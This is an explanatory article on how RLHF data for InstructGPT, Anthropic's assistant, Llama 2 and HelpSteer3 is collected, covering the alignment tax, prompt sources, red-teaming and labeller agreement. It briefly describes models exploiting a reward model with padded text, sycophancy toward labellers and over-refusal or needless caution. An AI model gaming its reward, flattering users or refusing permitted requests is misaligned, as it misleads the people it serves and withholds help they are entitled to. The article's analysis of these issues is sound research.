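# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how labeller data is collected, and what it does to truthfulness, toxicity and capability

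## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what is the alignment tax?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For a language model, these people are mostly paid workers, called labellers. They write good answers to sample requests and judge which of several machine-written answers is better. A second model learns to predict those judgements. It then scores the language model's answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way, made it the default model for its customers in January 2022, and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

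The alignment tax usually means the ability a model loses at other tasks while it learns to behave as people want, though some writers use the term for every extra expense of such training.

### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

RLHF begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, most of them from the internet. When given a request, it supplies a likely continuation, which is often not an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example in which the prompt (the text that a user gives the model) asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI started from, responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.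 This was a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could well come from a list of writing exercises, but it didn't help the user.

Making a model larger does not fix the problem by itself. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which is far larger than GPT-3, correctly names George W. Bush but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of years in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

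A user can get a base model to answer by putting a few worked examples before the request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 this help in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and they used the better one in the comparison. Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 71 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when GPT-3 had no such help. So GPT-3's failure to treat a request as a request explained only part of the labellers' preference.

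### The three stages

The moon-landing prompt shows what happens at each stage of the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used. The details of the answers below are invented.

The first stage collects demonstrations. Labellers read thousands of prompts and write the answer the model should give to each. For a request to explain the moon landing, the answer might be three short sentences about astronauts who flew to the moon in a rocket, walked around and came home. The developers then train the base model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts text, but all the text it now trains on consists of requests followed by good answers. As a result, when asked about the moon landing, the fine-tuned model tries to explain it.

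Some developers have stopped there. One reason to continue is that recognising a good answer is much easier than writing one, as Lambert points out, so a labeller gets more done in an hour by judging answers than by writing them. Another is that imitation shows the model only one acceptable answer to each prompt and doesn't show it which answers to avoid.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers the moon-landing prompt several times. It chooses its words partly by chance, so the answers differ. One is accurate but talks about orbital velocity. Another is simple and friendly but says the astronauts landed on Mars. A labeller ranks the answers, and each judgement that one response is better than another is called a comparison. The ranking is only relative, so an answer can come first even if all of them get the destination wrong. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward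 model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the kind of response that labellers prefer. The loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, determines how rankings are turned into numbers. Once trained, the reward model can score explanations of the moon landing that no labeller has read.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself, and labellers take no part in it. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response, which the reward model scores. An algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over thousands of prompts. Because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements, a policy optimised too strongly for the score can produce text that scores well but that people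 would dislike. To limit this, the developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from.

Developers can then collect new comparisons on the new policy's answers and repeat the process. InstructGPT's published answer to the real prompt begins "People went to the moon".

### Where the method came from, and its place in 2026

The method started with Atari games and simple simulated robots rather than language, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). People compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour and picked the better one, a model learned to predict their picks, and the game-playing program trained on the predictions. This approach was attractive because a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a rule for it.

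Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to text, training models to continue a passage in a given style and to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used almost the same procedure but extended it to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers typed into the company's test page. In their best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT was the first time the company had applied its alignment research, meaning research on making AI act as people intend, to a product.

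By 2026 human feedback is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from two others. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. With rubric rewards, another language model grades the response against a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks with no automatic check. Explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old is one such task, since no program can verify that the child would follow the explanation. AI models also supply preferences in place of labellers.

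In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece" of what developers do to a base model, mostly concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to put into words. Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, but that leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI, so it is hard to say how far a 2022 finding about labellers applies to a current model. Findings about comparisons probably still apply better than findings about demonstrations.

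### Helpful, honest and harmless

Labellers need some idea of what "better" means. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave the most influential answer in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the same three words. Amanda Askell, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, is an author of both papers.

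A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can. It asks for details it needs and ideally redirects misguided requests, for example by telling someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, that there are easier ways. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. It is also honest about its abilities and knowledge, and Askell and colleagues add that imitating the manner of a humble expert does not count as honesty. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues say that what counts as harm varies with the person, culture and setting.

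The criteria can conflict even when only one person's interests are involved, as when an honest remark hurts the feelings of the user who asked for it. Askell and colleagues think such conflicts may be superficial, because all three criteria might reduce to serving that person's overall interests. This would not resolve conflicts between people. If one user wants a bomb to use against others, no behaviour serves everybody, and an assistant cannot be fully aligned with any two people whose wishes differ. Somebody has to decide whose interests count, because the definition does not specify this.

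Honesty is also much harder to measure than it looks. A model is honest if its statements match what it takes to be true, and truthful if they match the world. A model that repeats a popular myth it learned from its training text is saying something false, but it is not lying in the relevant sense. Another model might encode the correct answer internally and still repeat the myth because users like it. Checking the facts in their statements would not distinguish the two models.

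Judging whether a model is honest requires knowing what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues, who called theirs "a big black box", saw no way to find out. They measured truthfulness instead, with two tests. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, they counted hallucinations, meaning anything in the answer that was not in the source. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They conceded that these tests captured only a small part of truthfulness, let alone honesty.

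Askell and colleagues kept the word "honesty" for one of their tests and ran into the same difficulty. Their models scored best in that category, which they found "a bit ironic", since the same models made things up freely in conversation. They suspected that the honesty questions tracked general ability more closely than the others did, and admitted that the test did not account for what a model knew. A good score on either team's tests is evidence of accuracy but little evidence of sincerity.

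### The alignment tax

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 Atari games paper, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The phrase has two senses, and Ouyang and colleagues use both in the same paper.

In the narrow sense, the alignment tax is the ability a model loses through alignment training, measured as a drop in test scores. In the InstructGPT research, the first models trained with reinforcement learning scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The tax can be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves a model's results.

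In the broad sense, the alignment tax is anything given up to align a system. In his undated essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike of the InstructGPT team counts lost performance, development expense and delay before release. InstructGPT needed relatively little computing. The final training of its largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a quadrillion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Staff, labellers and software cost more than the computing. Leike roughly guesses that the whole effort cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, and it took about nine months.

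Leike also proposes expressing lost performance as a monetary cost, based on how much extra computing the aligned model needs to regain its old level. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, though by the logic of the first example it should be 30, since only three of the four answers are extra.

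The tax matters mainly because it affects whether companies adopt alignment methods. Suppose two companies have equally good base models, and one uses an alignment method that makes its model worse at translation. Customers who need translation can switch to the other company, and switching is easy when they rent models over the internet. The first company then loses business or gives up the method. Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Even a company without rivals would have some reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and a delayed one earns nothing until its release. Ouyang and colleagues worry that if the tax is too high, developers of highly capable future systems may have reason to leave them unaligned.

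The reasoning is plausible, but Leike's evidence for it is thin. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and they spread more widely than DALL·E 2 did. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

The effect of an alignment tax also depends on which part of alignment is involved. Much of what RLHF did for InstructGPT was to make it do what customers asked, and most customers preferred it to base models of similar size, so nobody needs persuading to adopt that part. The pressure to skip alignment applies to behaviour customers did not ask for, such as refusing a request that would hurt a third party, or admitting ignorance when a confident answer would have pleased them.

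According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, Christiano sees two ways of dealing with the problem. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. A standard that bound every developer would make the tax easier to accept, since no competitor could then sell a version without it. Ouyang and colleagues tried to reduce the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the reinforcement learning, which recovered most, but not all, of the lost ability.

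## Where do the prompts come from, and what is collected for each kind?

GPT-3 rarely followed instructions, so its customers usually wrote the beginning of a text for it to continue. For example, a customer who wanted names for a baby boy might type a heading, list Alfred and Theo as the first two items and leave the third blank. OpenAI had plenty of prompts like this but few instructions of the kind its new model was supposed to follow, so it asked its labellers to write some.

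### The prompts that labellers wrote

Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds of labeller-written prompt, including plain and user-based prompts. For plain prompts, labellers made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. User-based prompts drew on what people on the waiting list for OpenAI's models had said in their applications they wanted to do. One labeller turned these plans into vague task descriptions, leaving out anything specific to an applicant, and others wrote prompts to fit the descriptions.

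A few-shot prompt contains an instruction and several worked examples, each with a query and its response. For the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet", a labeller might add four tweets and mark each as positive or negative. OpenAI could turn these into four training examples. In the first, the prompt consists of the instruction, tweets 2, 3 and 4 with their answers, and then tweet 1 without its answer. The demonstration is the missing answer, "Positive". In general, K query-response pairs give K training examples, each using the other K − 1 pairs as context.

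This saves labour, but the four examples share nearly all their text and cover only one task. The number of labeller-written prompts in the training data is therefore higher than the number of tasks the labellers thought of. The method probably also explains why the demonstrations are so short. On labeller-written prompts they average 38 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and half have 18 or fewer, while the prompts average 437. On customers' prompts the demonstrations average 88 tokens, still only a short paragraph.

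### The prompts that customers sent

OpenAI fine-tuned the first InstructGPT model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Because the model accepted instructions, customers began sending them, and these became the main source of prompts for the rest of the project.

OpenAI used only prompts from the Playground, its test page, and none from the products that customers had built. Consent was easier to get in the Playground because an alert warned users, whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, that OpenAI might train future models on their prompts. But these prompts show what developers were experimenting with, which may differ from what people asked for in the finished products.

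OpenAI removed prompts containing personal information from the training data. It also removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, such as when a developer reused a template with different endings. It kept at most about 200 prompts per organisation or per user (the paper gives both versions). The average customer contributed far fewer, about six in the PPO training set, which implies about 5,200 customers. OpenAI assigned all of an organisation's prompts to only one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on the test data just by learning a company's template.

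The three stages of training used different mixtures of the two sources:

| Training set | Labeller-written prompts | Customer prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses gives six comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any pairs that labellers declared equal.

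Labellers wrote 89 per cent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage. Customers wrote 80 per cent of the prompts for the second stage, reward modelling, and most of the prompts used after that.

### What customers asked for, and what they didn't

Labellers sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data by use case. The examples below are based on ones OpenAI made up to resemble real prompts.

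| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear that befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
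| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | An unclear fragment, such as "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Say how hydrogen and helium differ, using the facts supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

Public training datasets of the time concentrated on tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0, and compared both models with a GPT-3 fine-tuned on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to those of the demonstration-trained model only 30 per cent of the time, and the T0 model's 27 per cent. The test favoured OpenAI's data because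 its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but those were the people OpenAI wanted to serve.

The mix of prompts also affects how easily labellers can notice a false statement. In a closed-domain task, a labeller can check the answer against the supplied text. Labellers classed 19 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as closed-domain. For the other prompts, except those asking for fiction, labellers had to know the subject or look it up to catch an invented fact.

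Some kinds of request are rare in the data. Language-detection software classified about 96 per cent of it as English, and OpenAI thought the true figure might be 99 per cent. Labellers marked 6.9 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive but only 0.9 per cent of the SFT prompts, so the model saw very few demonstrations of how to answer a sensitive request. Questions with a false premise were also rare. When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

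Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. They didn't test this by adding more such prompts, and rare prompts don't always cause problems. InstructGPT could often handle prompts in French and prompts about code, though both were also rare. This may be because the model only has to do what the user asks, as it would with an ordinary English prompt. When a question has a false premise, such as one about why people should eat socks, the model has to challenge the premise instead of answering as asked.

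### Separate prompts for helpfulness and harm

OpenAI used the prompts its customers sent, while Anthropic also sought out prompts that would make a model misbehave. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of conversations and no demonstrations. For the helpful set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the red-team set, they attacked the model to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to get it to use abusive language or help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response.

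For training, the response the red team did not pick counted as the better one. But the conversation continued from the response they picked, so they led the model into worse behaviour turn by turn, and the data contain little good behaviour after the first exchange. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their data mostly showed the model what to avoid, and the easiest way to avoid harm is to refuse. They advise others to have workers pick the better response, although in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour and reward good behaviour at the same time.

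In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta also collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, using adversarial prompts for safety. For each safety comparison, annotators picked the response they preferred, and the team also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18 per cent of these comparisons, both were safe in 47 per cent, and neither was in 35 per cent. The team excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. When neither response is safe, the annotator's choice shows only which is less bad. Without the safety label, that choice would look the same as one between two good answers.

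*HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), presents 40,476 comparisons on prompts from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. About 46 per cent are general, 22 per cent concern code, 20 per cent are in languages other than English and 12 per cent concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The team excluded all unsafe requests and all requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose. This ruled out, for example, a novelist's question about how a hero might build a bomb.

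HelpSteer3 therefore leaves out some of the questions where a false answer could do the most damage. Even so, the team's two main reward models trained on it scored 90 and 94 per cent on the safety part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models. This is probably because they started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. A gap in the prompts matters less to a developer who starts from such a model than it did to OpenAI, which started from GPT-3.

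### Who writes the prompt, and who judges the answer

InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what the customer had meant. They marked about 8 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Anthropic's and Meta's workers wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted. But people who judge answers to their own prompts may favour the ones that agree with them, which would train the model to be sycophantic. Lambert credits this concern to John Schulman of the InstructGPT team and lists it as an open research question.

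The two roles are hard to separate in a live conversation. When a worker picks a response at every turn and the conversation continues from it, someone has to be there to write the next message. Bai and colleagues collected about four comparisons per conversation this way. For training, developers commonly treat each turn as a separate example, with everything before it as the prompt.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models, and asked annotators to compare only two versions of the final response. An altered conversation can stop making sense when the user's second message refers to something that only the original reply contained. The team read roughly a hundred altered conversations and judged this to be rare.

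The prompts for the reinforcement learning stage don't need a human author, because the reward model scores the responses. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their workers' conversations and another 369,000 that a language model wrote by imitating about ten human examples. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds. But Lambert says that writing prompts is now one of the main uses of human workers, along with tasks at the limit of what models can do, because the prompts determine which topics the model trains on.

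### Rankings and ratings

A rating scores one response on its own, whereas a ranking puts several in order. InstructGPT's labellers gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. The reward model was trained on the rankings. According to Lambert, this is still the usual practice, with ratings kept as supplementary information.

One advantage of rankings is that labellers can agree on them even when they use scales differently. Suppose a strict labeller gives two summaries 3 and 4, and a lenient one gives the same summaries 5 and 7. Their scores conflict, but they agree that the second summary is better. However, a ranking is only relative, so it doesn't show how good either summary is.

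Meta's annotators chose the response they preferred and recorded how strongly they preferred it, using four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The level is a good indication of how much a reward model can learn from a comparison. On new helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice 81 per cent of the time when the annotator had called it significantly better, but only 55 per cent at the lowest level, where chance would give 50.

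Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so annotators couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both responses. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements closest together and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than two points. This makes the data more consistent but removes some questions on which reasonable people disagree.

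A single verdict mixes different qualities. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses and describes, has four people judge each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. They give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so a researcher can look for cases in which the more truthful response lost overall.

In HelpSteer3's code comparisons, annotators judged comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons scored 55 per cent on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons scored 67 per cent.

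Developers also have to decide how many responses to show, and which. OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine responses, which gave many comparisons per prompt. Meta showed only two, mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. The choice of pair can matter a good deal. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which used a large language model as the judge, training on random pairs raised the model's TruthfulQA score from 0.468 to 0.524, while training on pairs of one very good and one very bad response raised it to 0.618. But the good-and-bad pairs slightly lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions, which random pairs raised.

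### Why comparisons should come from the current model

A demonstration doesn't depend on any particular model, so a developer can reuse it on the next base model. Comparisons go out of date sooner because they are judgements of one model's answers at one time. Meta's team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its budget to comparisons after it checked 180 demonstrations against its fine-tuned model's answers and found the model often competitive with the human writers.

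Suppose the early answers about the moon landing are all short, and the longer ones among them are better because they mention the rocket and the return home. Labellers prefer those, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes longer and longer answers until most of the text is padding. The reward model hasn't learned to score padded answers lower because the data contain no comparisons of them.

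*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more formally that if a reward model can't match human judgement perfectly, the version that best fits the original model's answers generally won't be the one that best fits the later policy's answers. Even unlimited comparisons of the original model's answers wouldn't fix this. Researchers call comparisons on-policy if the answers come from the policy being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that developers use "on-policy" loosely, often meaning only that the answers come from the same family of models.

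InstructGPT's comparisons mostly used answers from the supervised models, with some from PPO models. Anthropic and Meta planned their collection to keep the comparisons close to the model being trained. At Meta, Touvron and colleagues gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, and collected new ones on the latest model before each round of training. Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. As the models improved, the share of pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart grew sharply. Newer comparisons therefore match the policy better, but more of them are between similar answers, from which a reward model learns least.

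Bai and colleagues collected data in three rounds:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

They then trained one model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round and another on the same number drawn equally from all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The amount of data can't explain this, but other differences might. The newer answers were better as well as more recent, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their workers' judgement improved during the project.

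Two more recent results support this. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPO performed significantly worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting models or trained on different prompts. Lambert cites this as evidence for on-policy data, but it supports a broader rule that a reward model should be trained under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. *CroCo* (2026) tests whether it matters which model wrote the answers being compared. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. EuroLLM-9B beat its starting point in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on comparisons of its own answers. When it trained on another model's answers, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

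A weak model may do better with other models' answers at first. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained several small models by DPO on comparisons made by an AI judge, then measured how often a second judge preferred the models' answers to a set of reference answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from a fixed set written by other models. Zephyr 7B, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. After that first round, though, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of the fixed set. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples to learn which answers the judge prefers, and later needs good ones. If Zephyr's early answers were all poor, comparing them with each other would teach it little about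 good ones.

HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that on-policy data, meaning comparisons of the trained model's own answers, isn't essential. Its responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was not among them. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 using a reward model trained on the English comparisons, its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. They didn't try fresh comparisons of Llama 3.3's own answers, which might have raised the score further.

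Fresh human comparisons are expensive and hard to schedule. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer needs a model worth judging from the start, or it may pay for comparisons of answers from a model it has no confidence in. AI judges are cheaper and always available, which makes it much easier to stay on-policy. Meta had moved towards generated data by Llama 3. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes the Llama 3 report: "most of our training data is model-generated". As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can't check how closely current developers follow the rule.

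## Who are the labellers, and what are they told to reward?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and judged the finished models. OpenAI kept the team small so its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

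### How OpenAI chose its labellers

Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who would notice harmful text and who understood what different groups of people prefer. They used four criteria:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and responses in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were sexual, violent or political. The researchers had marked the same set and checked how often the candidates agreed with them.
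2. Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

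The researchers looked for 75 per cent agreement with their own sensitivity labels and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They did not apply these cutoffs strictly, and the final choice of labellers was subjective.

This process favoured people who thought like the researchers. A candidate could be rejected for ranking answers differently, even with good reasons. But 75 per cent agreement is not a strict standard for rankings, since the researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time.

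Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 74 per cent were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Men slightly outnumbered women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent and Americans 17 per cent. About 89 per cent had a university degree, but none had a doctorate. All 19 said the instructions were clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. More than half the team didn't answer, and people who disliked the job may have been less likely to respond.

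### What the labellers did

A labeller saw a prompt and one response at a time. They scored the response from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. They then ranked the responses, and OpenAI encouraged ties between those of similar quality.

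An earlier version of the form asked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because labellers had to guess from the prompt alone how someone would use the text. A toxic paragraph could hurt a chatbot's user but help a developer building a toxicity filter.

Labellers skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. The labelled data therefore probably contain a smaller share of specialised questions than the customers' prompts do.

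The labellers could also use a shared chat room to ask the researchers about difficult cases. The replies filled gaps in the written instructions and brought the labellers' standard closer to the researchers' own. The researchers revised the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure.

### The definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI published the instructions it used for the final evaluations. They define a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It should be clear and concise, answer the question the user meant to ask, and ask for clarification if the request is too confusing. It shouldn't assume that "football" means American football, or invent context the task doesn't require. For example, a polite reply to an email shouldn't add that the user is free next weekend, but the model may invent details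 when asked to write an email to Socrates.

A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary, for example, should contain only information from the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear." InstructGPT failed to meet this standard when it offered theories about eating socks after meditation.

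A harmless response doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. It avoids abuse, bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity. Under the instructions, sexual or violent content counts against a response only when the user hasn't asked for it.

These aims can conflict. In most cases the labeller should prefer the more truthful and harmless response, but a more helpful one should win if it meets three conditions:

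- It is much more helpful than the alternative.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan for Lisbon. One response is a detailed itinerary that gets a museum's closing time wrong by half an hour, and the other is a single accurate but vague sentence. The labeller should prefer the itinerary. If the user had asked about the dose of a medicine, a small error would be a reason to prefer the vaguer answer.

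When two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the labeller should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or call it a tie if it isn't clear which that is. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest that labellers ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Labellers still have to decide what counts as "much" or "slightly", and asking which response they would prefer makes their own taste part of the standard.

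### Helpfulness came first in training but not in the final evaluations

The rule that truthfulness and harmlessness usually come first applied only to the final evaluations. When labellers produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first.

Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first during training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI's customers built products with different levels of risk, so a refusal that suited one product might ruin another. The model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests. The researchers left these problems for later work. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because those were what they really cared about.

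The switch makes some of InstructGPT's failures less surprising. The model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. This is only weak evidence that RLHF can't teach a model to refuse, because OpenAI had told the labellers to reward helpfulness above all.

Any improvement in truthfulness came from data collected with truthfulness as a secondary goal, so making it the main goal might have produced a larger improvement. OpenAI didn't test this, and a model trained that way might also have become more evasive.

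Comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 are still fair, since the same people judged both models by the same rules. But the labellers who made the training data also took part in the final evaluations, and may have carried over the habit of putting helpfulness first. As a partial check, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, who produced no training data. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did.

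OpenAI also told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows, which may have unintentionally made InstructGPT too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers favoured cautious answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

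### How often labellers agreed

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of comparisons. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time. The held-out labellers, who were not screened, agreed on 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the held-out group may have judged easier pairs. There is no evidence here that screening made labellers more consistent with one another.

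Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a labeller's choice. Suppose that in each pair one response is more popular, and that each labeller picks it with probability *p*. Two labellers agree if both pick the popular response, which has probability *p*², or if both pick the other one, which has probability (1 − *p*)². If they agree 73 per cent of the time, then:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73

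2*p*² − 2*p* + 0.27 = 0

*p* = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

A predictor does best by always naming the more popular response, which matches a single labeller's choice about 84 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 87 per cent for the held-out labellers.

This calculation assumes that there are no ties, that labellers choose independently and that the predictor isn't given the labeller's identity. If labellers have stable individual tastes, a predictor with that information could do better than 84 per cent.

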